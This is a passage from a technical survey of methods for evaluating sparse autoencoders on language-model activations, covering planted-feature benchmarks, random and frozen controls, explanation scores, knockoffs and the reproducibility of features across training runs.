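where bᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is a random positive strength. About 20 features were active at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active codes, so they started with the correct settings, which nobody knows for a real model. For each planted direction, the researchers then looked for an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

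They compared four types of SAE, which differ mainly in how they keep the codes sparse. TopK keeps the 20 largest codes for each example. BatchTopK keeps the largest codes across a whole batch, so some examples get more than 20 and others fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each code. A Matryoshka SAE is also trained to reconstruct the activation using only the first part of its dictionary, for several sizes of that part.

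When all features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK found 3, while TopK found 99.9%.

An SAE can reconstruct well with the wrong atoms, as a rough calculation shows. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with it. Subtracting the vector's component along that direction removes 0.33², or about 11%, of its squared length. Twenty such steps leave 0.89²⁰, or about 10%. An encoder that chose atoms one at a time this way could therefore explain about 90% of the variance with a random dictionary.

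TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to determine the directions. The other three SAEs failed because of how they were built or trained, not because the data were ambiguous in the way that rotated normal factors are. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK succeeded even though this limit didn't match every example, since the number of active features varied around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

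In a second experiment, the features had very unequal frequencies, as they seem to have in language models. The most common was active in about one example in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Each of the four types explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

These percentages count every direction equally. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE that finds only common features can therefore describe much of what happens in a typical example. This is little help for monitoring, because a backdoor or a dangerous request may be a feature that is rarely active.

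### Planted hierarchies and correlations

Real features depend on one another. A text about golden retrievers is also about dogs, and some topics tend to occur together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger benchmark with both kinds of dependence. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only when its parent is, and each parent can have at most one active child at a time. Random correlations also link features across the trees.

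The recommended SAE has 4,096 atoms, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect dictionaries to be smaller than the number of features in a real language model. Even a perfect SAE of this size would leave three quarters of the planted features without an atom of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat each code as a detector for the planted feature closest to its atom, and average the F1 scores over the codes.

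Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not isolate. With more active codes, the SAEs missed fewer occurrences of a feature but produced more false positives. Stronger correlations between features improved reconstruction but slightly lowered F1, which fits earlier evidence that SAEs merge features that often occur together.

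The benchmark also included Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose atoms one at a time, as in the calculation above. They had the best reconstruction of all the types but were among the worst at recovering the planted features, so reconstruction error would have been a poor way to choose between types. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well.

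### Does success on planted data carry over?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound on difficulty, because its activations are constructed as sums of sparse directions, just as SAEs assume. They argue that an SAE that fails there is very unlikely to work on a real model. They also point out that the benchmark reproduces several patterns from language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of individual codes despite poor reconstruction, and supervised probes beat SAEs.

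The argument is sound only if the planted data are no harder than real activations, and the 100-dimensional experiment of Korznikov and colleagues is probably harder in one respect. Each planted direction in that experiment typically has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.35 with its closest neighbour. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would overlap that much only if there were more than 10⁶⁰ of them. Real features may lie closer together than random directions when their meanings are related, but nobody knows how often. The corresponding figure in SynthSAEBench is 0.15, which its creators estimate is the overlap that about a billion features would have in a model of Gemma's size.

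Results on planted data also depend heavily on the settings. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 planted features in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the number of active codes rose from 20 to 50. Korznikov and colleagues found the opposite on SynthSAEBench. For TopK, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest atom rose from 0.64 with 20 active codes to 0.83 with 100, though only about 34 features were active.

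Even the ranking of methods differs between studies. Matryoshka SAEs ranked first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests but last when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark, with an average similarity of 0.31 to 0.38. The two groups used different measures and training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that Matryoshka SAEs are prone to atoms that never become active, and they changed the training to reduce this. The name "Matryoshka" therefore doesn't specify a method precisely enough to apply one study's results to another.

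If a procedure recovers planted features, we know it can work when its assumptions hold. If it fails, we also learn that reconstruction error would not have revealed the problem. To learn more about a specific model, evaluators could plant features in a space of the same dimension as its activations and vary the unknowns, such as the number of features, their frequencies and their correlations. If a procedure recovers the features only within a narrow range of these values, its results on real activations deserve little trust.

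### Models that play board games

Board games are a middle case between planted data and ordinary language. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used two small language models, one trained on written records of chess games and one on records of Othello games. The records list only the moves, but anyone who knows the rules can work out where every piece stands. The chess model evidently tracks the position, since it makes a legal move 99.8% of the time and linear probes can read the board from its activations.

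Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs on each model and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they took each fact of the form "there is a white knight on f3", found the code that detected it best, and averaged the F1 scores over all 768 such facts in chess. For reconstruction of the board, they used 1,000 games to find codes that were right at least 95% of the time when they signalled a certain piece on a certain square. They then tried to rebuild the board from these codes in another 1,000 games. As a control, they trained SAEs on a model of the same design with random weights. The best scores were:

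| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: board | Othello: coverage | Othello: board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The SAEs found real structure, since the control failed almost completely. But coverage of 0.48 alongside a board score of 0.85 means that many facts had no code of their own. A code might detect a knight on f3 only as part of a common arrangement of pieces, with several such codes together detecting the knight in most cases. A reader who assumed that each code represented a single square would misread many of them.

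The test also showed differences between SAEs that the usual scores did not. SAEs with 8,192 dictionary atoms did no better than those with 4,096 on reconstruction and sparsity, but they did better on coverage and board reconstruction.

Karvonen and colleagues still had to choose how to label the board. Readable features typically described it relative to the player about to move, such as "my king" rather than "the white king". The researchers used only activations from just before White's moves, when both descriptions refer to the same piece. If they had included Black's moves, a perfect code for "my king" would have scored badly against labels for the white king. They also acknowledge that they chose the list of facts themselves, and that nobody has a comparable list for natural language.

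### Freezing part of the SAE

On ordinary language models, evaluators can use controls instead of known factors. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 73,728 and 131,072 atoms. They also trained three restricted versions of each SAE on the same data. In the first, the atoms stayed fixed at random directions and training changed only the encoder. In the second, which they call soft-frozen, each atom could move as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder's directions stayed random, so training could adjust only the atoms and the threshold at which each code became active.

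They compared the versions on four tests. The first was explained variance. The second was an automated explanation score, in which a language model reads texts that strongly activate a code and writes a short description of what they have in common. Another model then uses the description to tell 50 texts that activate the code from 50 that do not. The score is the second model's accuracy, so random guessing would give 0.5.

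The third test, sparse probing, starts from a labelled concept, such as the language of a text or the profession of the person it describes. The evaluator picks the code whose average activation differs most between examples with and without the concept, trains a simple classifier on that code alone, and measures its accuracy. A variant uses the top five codes. In the fourth test, the evaluator edits codes to change one fact in the model's answer while preserving others.

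These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 active codes, averaged over three runs:

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen atoms | Frozen atoms | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one code | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five codes | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

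On explanations, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the controls match fully trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for explanations, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single control achieved all three scores. The probing score comes from the SAE with frozen atoms and the editing score from the soft-frozen one, which scored only 0.66 on probing. The fully frozen versions explained much less variance than fully trained SAEs, including with JumpReLU SAEs, where they reached 0.58 and 0.60 against 0.85. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the codes had an explanation score above 0.7.

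The soft-frozen SAE is also a weak control, because its atoms can learn a good deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of about 37 degrees. An atom of length one can then have the form

d = 0.8 d₀ + 0.6 v,

where d₀ is its random start and v is any direction perpendicular to it. If v is a real feature, the atom has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. The closest of 73,728 random atoms would typically manage only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the soft-frozen atoms could reach a given feature direction. That calculation concerns exact alignment, and an atom can be useful without it.

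They chose the limit of 0.8 because ordinary SAEs also seemed to move little at first. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 0.80 of the variance, compared with 0.86 at the end, though most of its atoms were still close to their random starts. They also tried stricter limits. With a minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, probing fell to 0.64 and explained variance to 0.69, but the editing score was still 0.68. A generous limit therefore probably doesn't explain the editing result.

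The two fully frozen versions are more informative because they separate the two halves of an SAE. Explanation scores and sparse probing depend only on when a code is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with frozen atoms still does well on single-code probing, so a good probing score is almost no evidence about the atoms, and someone who plans to add an atom to a model's activations cannot rely on it. The result does not show that random codes detect concepts, because the encoder in this version is fully trained.

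The size of a gap also depends on the lowest score an SAE can get. In probing, guessing earns 0.5. With five codes, the SAE with frozen atoms was wrong on 20% of examples and the fully trained one on 15%, so the control made a third more errors. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others, so an edit that does nothing earns about 0.5. One Llama control failed to train. It explained none of the variance and had a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. At that layer and the later of the two Gemma layers, the editing test barely distinguished a good SAE from a useless one.

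Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per version, a comparison can easily miss a real difference, so the 19 non-significant probing and editing results do not show that the versions perform equally well. The results support Korznikov and colleagues' more cautious conclusion that these scores alone are not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs.

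Frozen versions of TopK also scored close to the fully trained version on Gemma, and from this they conclude that TopK's success with planted directions was an artefact of the simplified data. That does not follow, because if the scores cannot detect whether an SAE has recovered the true features, similar scores cannot show that TopK failed to recover them.

They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three controls on the same data, run every version through the same tests, repeat with several random seeds where possible, and report the gap on each test separately. Researchers have begun to use similar controls in applied work. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) compares edits intended to stop a model revealing personal information with matched random edits, to check whether measures such as the rate of leaked email addresses differ between the two.

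Planted data can also show which tests are worth running. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the scores in SAEBench, a widely used set of SAE tests. He measured how much each score changed when recomputed on the same SAE with a new random seed, how well it agreed with true recovery on planted data, and how well it separated SAEs at different stages of training. Two scores, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, failed more than one of these checks at their standard settings, and Chanin advises against using them.

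### Extracting features from an untrained model

A different control keeps the SAE and randomises the model under study. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions of these models that had learned little or nothing. One version was the model before its first training step. In another, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weights. A third kept only the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

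They scored explanations with a variant of the test above, in which a language model is given texts with some tokens marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the right tokens are marked. On the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction scores were also similar in many settings. On the smallest models, the random versions scored lower, which agrees with earlier results for a one-layer model.

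Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so the same word had a different vector each time it occurred. Explanation scores fell to near chance, which shows that the test can fail. The scores for the random models therefore reflected something real, which leaves the question of what there could be to explain in an untrained model.

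The simplest answer is the words themselves. A random network has not learned anything, but it still converts the same word into similar activations each time. Suppose that its input is a sum of sparse features plus noise, x = Dz + e, where the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + We.

The output has the same sparse features z, with WD as the new dictionary. A code that responds to the word "tennis" in a random model therefore correctly describes that model, and "mentions of tennis" is a correct explanation of the code. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues also found signs that a random network's nonlinear steps can make its activations look sparser than its inputs. They do not claim to know which effect matters more in language models.

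To look for more than single words, they measured how widely a code's activation was spread over different tokens. If token t receives a share pₜ of the total activation in the code's strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ.

Entropy is zero for a code that responds to only one token. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features, but stayed low in the random models. High entropy is not sufficient evidence of meaning, because the codes from the noise control also had high entropy.

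The board games gave such a different result because no single token contains the position of a knight. A model has to combine the moves to work it out, and a random model does not do this. The control is therefore more informative for some features than for others. Common French words alone identify a French text, so a random model may well yield codes that detect French. Such a code would be accurate, and an alarm could use it, but that would not show that the trained model had learned anything about languages. A random model should not be able to match a code for irony or for an opponent's threat, so the accuracy of such a code would be evidence of learning.

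Heap and colleagues show that an average explanation score can be equally high when most codes follow single words. They do not claim that SAEs find only such codes in trained models.

### What explanation scores miss

The rules for choosing test examples explain part of these results. When the inactive examples are random texts, a vague description can often separate them from the active ones. If a code responds only to tennis, the description "sport" will still separate the two groups almost perfectly, because few random texts concern sport. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a harder set of texts, which do not activate the code but do activate another code with a similar atom. It also uses two language models to test each other's descriptions.

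The examples may reveal the answer to someone who has not read the description. Suppose the active texts always end at the word that activates the code, while the inactive ones end at random places. A simple rule about where a text ends would then score well. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if it beats every such rule on the same examples. In one test, scores varied with how the texts were cropped, but the test did not show that this changed the ranking of the features. Published rankings may therefore be correct even where the scores are too high.

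Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, also object that testing on randomly drawn tokens can give an incomplete description a perfect score. Their example is a code that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about one token in 10,000. If the evaluator draws 100 tokens at random, there is a 99% chance that none activates the code. A description that mentions only Socrates then gets a perfect score, as would any other description that predicts no activation on those tokens. Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive examples, like that of Korznikov and colleagues, largely avoid this problem.

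Their other objection, which also applies to balanced tests, is that checking only whether a code is active ignores how strongly it is active. Zhang and Wang instead show a language model three texts, one each from the low, middle and high range of a code's activation, and ask it to put them in order using the description. Random guessing gives the right order one time in six. To check the method, they took 80 artificial features and wrote a second, wrong description for each that swapped the middle and high ranges. Their test identified the correct description for all 80 features. An older test, based on predicting activation on a fixed scale, did so for 67, and tests that only distinguish active from inactive texts did so for at most 22. The low last figure is expected because both descriptions imply the same pattern of active and inactive texts.

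They applied the test to more than 600 SAEs and divided each SAE's codes by dominance, a code's average share of the total activation. Accuracy was 61.8% for the most dominant quarter of codes and 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small, and two of the seven SAE types did not show it clearly. But the dominant codes contribute most to any account of what the model is doing, so an average that weights all codes equally slightly overstates how readable that account is.

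Explanation scores also leave out the atoms. Zhang and Wang found one code that responded to "the" and another that responded to words such as "their" and "whose". The codes activated on 316 and 57 tokens, with only 7 tokens in common. An evaluator could describe each code accurately, and both would score well. Yet their atoms had a cosine similarity of 0.74, so the SAE may have split a single direction in the model between two codes.

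### Limiting false discoveries with knockoffs

These controls assess an SAE as a whole. But when someone searches thousands of codes for those related to one labelled concept, some codes will match the labels by chance, as with the chance floor for MCC. The knockoff method limits the share of these chance matches among the selected codes. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied it to SAE codes.

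A knockoff is an artificial copy of a code that the evaluator creates without looking at the labels. Knockoffs must have the same correlations with one another and with the other codes as the originals do. More exactly, swapping any set of codes with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all codes and knockoffs unchanged. Suppose the labels mark positive film reviews, and a code for "film" is correlated with a code for "wonderful". The "film" code will be correlated with the labels even if it adds no information about them. But its knockoff has the same correlation with "wonderful", so the knockoff will look about as relevant as the original.

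The evaluator fits one model that predicts the labels from all the codes and all the knockoffs, and computes for each code j

Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|,

where βⱼ is the weight of the code and β̃ⱼ that of its knockoff. For an irrelevant code, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of codes with W below −t therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant codes have W above t. The evaluator selects all codes with W of at least τ, where τ is the smallest t for which

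(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

If the distribution of the codes is known, the expected share of irrelevant codes in the selection is at most q. With q = 0.1, 20 codes above t and one below −t just meet the condition, since (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1.

Enkhbayar used an SAE for Pythia-70M with 32,768 codes, and 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled as positive or negative. He kept the 512 codes with the highest average activation and set q to 0.1. The method selected 129 of them, with τ = 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 codes had a W of −0.158 or lower.

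He goes too far in concluding that about 75% of the codes he examined carry no relevant signal. The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, and a relevant code can fail to stand out from its knockoff. If two codes carry the same information, neither adds anything once the other is known, so the method may select neither. He also treats strongly negative values of W as a sign of misleading features, although irrelevant codes produce such values by chance.

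The guarantee is only approximate here. Enkhbayar constructed the knockoffs as if the codes followed a joint normal distribution, but most SAE codes are zero on most inputs. Keeping only the 512 most active codes also excluded rare ones, which planted-data experiments suggest are the hardest to recover. q limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so the share among these 129 codes could be higher than 10%.

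Knockoffs protect against accidental matches but not against entangled features. A code that responds equally to French and tennis adds information about whether a text is French, so it can pass. Codes from a frozen SAE or a random model can also pass if they carry information about the labels. The method is most useful for narrowing a long list of candidates to those worth testing further.

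## Repeating the extraction and comparing the results

An evaluator can test statistical identifiability without labels or known factors by running the extraction again from a different random start and checking whether the same features come back, apart from their order and other allowed changes. Anyone who can train one SAE can do this by training another.

### Matching two dictionaries

Suppose two runs produce dictionaries with m atoms each, all of length one. Their order is arbitrary, so the evaluator has to pair them before comparing anything. A standard method, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the one-to-one pairing π with the highest total similarity. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, average the similarities of the pairs:

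PW-MCC = (1/m) max_π Σᵢ |dᵢ · d′_π(i)|.

This is the MCC from the section on labels, with the atoms of a second run in place of the factors and cosines in place of correlations. Because it uses the absolute value, an atom and its opposite count as a perfect match. This is lenient for an ordinary SAE, whose codes cannot be negative, because the two atoms are then active on different inputs.

PW-MCC is an average, so a value of 0.6 could mean that half the atoms match perfectly and the rest have a similarity of 0.2, or that every atom has a similarity of about 0.6. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore reports three numbers. The first two are the mean similarity of each atom to its closest counterpart and the share of atoms whose similarity to that counterpart exceeds 0.7. The third and strictest is the share of atoms that get the same partner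 whether the evaluator matches the atoms or the encoder's directions, with both similarities above 0.7.

The threshold of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the one closest to a given atom typically has a similarity of only about 0.15. But two atoms with a similarity of 0.7 still point about 45 degrees apart, so adding one to a model's activations makes a noticeably different edit from adding the other.

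Matching atoms says nothing yet about when they are active. Using the same pairing, the evaluator can run both SAEs on the same inputs and compare their codes. If A and A′ are the sets of active codes for an input, after matching, their overlap is

|A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|.

If each run has 40 active codes and the two runs share 23, the overlap is 23/57, or 0.40. The overlap gives a barely active code the same weight as a dominant one, so it helps to also report the error of the codes, which is the distance between the two matched code vectors divided by their average length.

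With many runs, each feature can have its own stability score. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each atom of one run, they computed the share of the other 95 runs that contained an atom with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if this share is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report stability across seeds together with the share of dead features, which never activate, and the share of duplicates.

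### What to change between runs

Changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights tests whether training on fixed data has a unique result. The test only works if the two runs start from different weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, say Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. They suspect this explains why other researchers could match features so well between neighbouring layers. In the extreme case of the SAEs with frozen random atoms from the previous section, dictionaries would agree perfectly if the runs shared a seed and only by chance if they didn't.

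Changing the training text as well tests whether the features depend on the sample. Changing the underlying model tests the broader claim that separately trained models share features. Features from different models must be compared by their codes on the same inputs. The two models' coordinates have no natural correspondence, so the cosine between their atoms is meaningless unless the coordinates are first aligned.

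Changing the size of the representation can show how many features the data support. In *Leveraging Task Structures for Improved Identifiability in Neural Network Representations*, Chen, Horwood and colleagues (2023) applied this test outside SAEs, to networks trained to predict 80 properties of superconductors from their chemical formulas. They added a step designed to separate the factors and compared five training runs in pairs. The average MCC between runs was 98.9% with five codes, 96.9% with ten, 84.6% with 20 and 46.3% with 40. They conclude that the 80 properties contain at most 10 to 20 independent tasks. When they instead skipped the separating step and aligned the runs with a linear map before scoring, agreement at 40 codes was 78.6%, so the runs still shared much of their information but divided it among the codes differently.

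### The dispute over SAEs

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order, changing only the initial weights. By the strictest of the three measures above, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs and seemed to level off above zero. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, but not a universal list of the model's features.

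Song and colleagues dispute the pessimism that followed. They argue that researchers should treat consistency as a main criterion for judging SAEs, since otherwise each new run makes the work of labelling features start again. They also report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on the same language model. The two experiments differ in almost every other respect:

| | Paulo and Belrose | Song and colleagues |
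|---|---|---|
| Activations | Output of the sixth feed-forward block | Residual stream at layer 8 |
| Dictionary | 32,768 atoms | 16,384 atoms |
| Training | 8 billion tokens | 500 million tokens |
| Choice of settings | Not selected for agreement | Selected for the highest agreement |
| Measure | Share of features that pass the strict test | Mean similarity of matched atoms |
| Result | 42% | 0.80 |

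(The residual stream is the running total that each layer of the model adds to.)

The choice of measure explains some of the gap, but not all of it. A feature with a similarity of 0.65 counts as 0.65 in a mean but as zero in a share of features above a higher threshold. In Paulo and Belrose's experiment, however, the average similarity was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder pairings agreed and 0.33 where they did not, so the overall mean must also have been below 0.72.

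Dictionary size probably explains more of the difference. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less, and theirs was twice as large as that of Song and colleagues. Song and colleagues also selected the settings that gave the highest agreement, which must have raised their figure, so it describes what is attainable rather than what a typical SAE achieves. The difference in training should have had the opposite effect, since longer training increased overlap and Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens.

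The papers also disagree about which type of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues attribute the 30% overlap to standard SAEs, which use a ReLU function and a sparsity penalty. Paulo and Belrose in fact used TopK by default, and found that standard SAEs overlapped more. Song and colleagues found TopK ahead of the standard type, whose average suffered from a large number of rarely active features. The later results of Gerasimov and colleagues on GPT-2 side with Paulo and Belrose:

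| SAE type | Active codes | Explained variance | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The standard SAE was the most repeatable and had the worst reconstruction. In TopK SAEs, each increase in the number of active codes improved reconstruction and reduced stability. But the two goals do not always conflict, since JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with a third as many unstable features.

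The number of active codes can matter far more than the type. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after a billion training tokens, about 64% of features were stable with 64 active codes, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. More training does not remove the problem. In the main setting of Gerasimov and colleagues, the share of unstable features levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens.

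Features that are active more often also tend to match better across runs. Song and colleagues found a mean similarity of 0.51 for atoms active less than about 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for the most frequent ones. But frequency alone is a weak guide to whether an individual feature is stable. *Neighbor Crowding* measured how well statistics from a single run could rank stable features above unstable ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Frequency alone scored 0.61, and six statistics together scored 0.87. Most of that performance came from how closely other atoms in the same dictionary crowd around the feature. Someone with only one SAE can therefore make an informed guess about which of its features would reappear in another run.

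Song and colleagues support their case with a uniqueness theorem. If no two different codes with at most k active entries give the same activation, then exact reconstruction of suitable data determines the dictionary up to order and scale. But real SAEs do not reconstruct exactly, and the theorem assumes a very large variety of examples. For 16 atoms with three active at a time, its formula gives about 940,000, while their own test of that size used 50,000. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the TopK SAE recovered the planted dictionary with a score of 0.97. The standard SAE scored 0.63. Because the test used only eight dimensions, two unrelated random dictionaries would score about 0.6, so the standard SAE had learned almost nothing about the planted directions.

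### Why stable atoms can have unstable codes

All these measures compare directions. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues show that two runs could have identical dictionaries and still describe the same input differently. They therefore define an SAE as identifiable only if a single signed permutation brings both the dictionaries and the codes of any two runs close together.

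Four atoms in a plane are enough to see why:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (2, 1)/√5, d₄ = (1, 2)/√5.

The activation (3, 3) equals both 3d₁ + 3d₂ and √5 d₃ + √5 d₄. Both descriptions are exact and use two atoms with positive codes. Two runs could learn the same four atoms, but one could use d₁ and d₂ for this activation while the other used d₃ and d₄. Their dictionary similarity would be 1 and the overlap of their active sets would be 0. If someone had labelled the four atoms, the two runs would give entirely different explanations of the same input.

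Theorem 3.2 generalises this example. For any number of active codes from two upwards, given enough dimensions and atoms, there is a dictionary for which every continuous encoder has an alternative. The alternative is also continuous, uses no more active codes and stays within the same error tolerance, but it activates different atoms on some inputs. Stable atoms therefore do not guarantee stable codes. The theorem only shows that such a dictionary exists, and the one in the proof is artificial, with every atom confined to a small subspace, so whether a particular SAE's codes are unstable has to be measured.

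### A condition that rules out rival codes

Rival descriptions exist when a few atoms can stand in for a few others. Researchers in compressed sensing, which reconstructs signals from few measurements, exclude this with the restricted isometry property. For some δ below 1, every code z with few enough active entries must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖².

The condition requires the atoms in any small group to behave almost as if they were perpendicular. The plane example violates it. Subtracting one description of (3, 3) from the other gives the nonzero code z = (3, 3, −√5, −√5), for which Dz = 0, so the left-hand inequality fails.

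Nobody can check this condition for a real dictionary. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active at a time, there are more than 10⁹⁶ groups to test. Nelson and colleagues relax it by requiring it only for groups that arise in practice, namely the atoms active on one input combined with those active on another. For such a group S they measure

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σᵢ (λᵢ − 1)²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table of cosines between the atoms in S. For atoms of length one, R(S) equals the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the others in the group, averaged over the atoms. It is zero if they are all perpendicular. Testing every pair of inputs would still take too long, so they take the 80 atoms with the largest codes for a single input, before the SAE discards all but 40.

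For comparison, 80 random directions in 768 dimensions give an R of about 0.10. The TopK SAE on Pythia had an R of 0.183, and adding R to the training loss as a penalty reduced a related SAE's R to 0.114. But R is an average, and the condition depends on the worst case. Two identical atoms among the 80 would raise R by only 0.025 but would still violate the condition, because either could replace the other.

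Theorem 3.6 covers two SAEs that reconstruct every input with an error of at most ε and meet the relaxed condition at level δ. It assumes that the learned atoms occur in varied combinations, so that for each atom there are two inputs whose active sets have only that atom in common. It also assumes that the strengths of the active codes vary in every direction. Under these conditions, some signed permutation aligns both the atoms and the codes of the two SAEs, with errors that shrink to zero as ε does.

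The proof considers the subspace spanned by the atoms in each active set. Since both SAEs reconstruct the same inputs closely, each subspace of one must nearly coincide with a subspace of the other. Two subspaces that share exactly one atom meet in a line along that atom. The corresponding subspaces of the other SAE must meet in nearly the same line, which gives the matching atom. Once the atoms match, the condition allows only one code per input. While checking the argument with Lean, a proof-checking program, Nelson and colleagues found that their original assumption about varied strengths was too weak, and they replaced it.

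The theorem requires a much smaller error than real SAEs achieve. Its bound on ε depends on a constant ζ for how varied the codes are:

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k (α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²).

The constant ζ cannot exceed the length of a code, and the condition limits that length relative to the input. So for k = 40 and inputs of length one, the error must be below about 0.007 on every input, even with the most favourable values. The TopK SAE on Pythia had a mean squared error of 0.166, or a typical error of about 0.4. The theorem indicates which properties should help, but it does not guarantee that any of the SAEs trained on real activations is identifiable.

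### Dictionaries and codes in practice

Nelson and colleagues tested three changes to the TopK SAE, one after another. AbsTopK keeps the codes with the largest absolute values and allows negative ones. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds the penalty on R. The third variant also replaces the one-step encoder with one that revises its codes five times. All had 4,096 atoms. The table gives the mean similarity of matched atoms and the overlap of active sets, for synthetic data with random planted directions and for layer 12 of Pythia-160M:

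| SAE | Synthetic: atoms | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia: atoms | Pythia: overlap | Pythia: code error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.492 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.212 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.256 |
| iSAE, multistep encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.297 |

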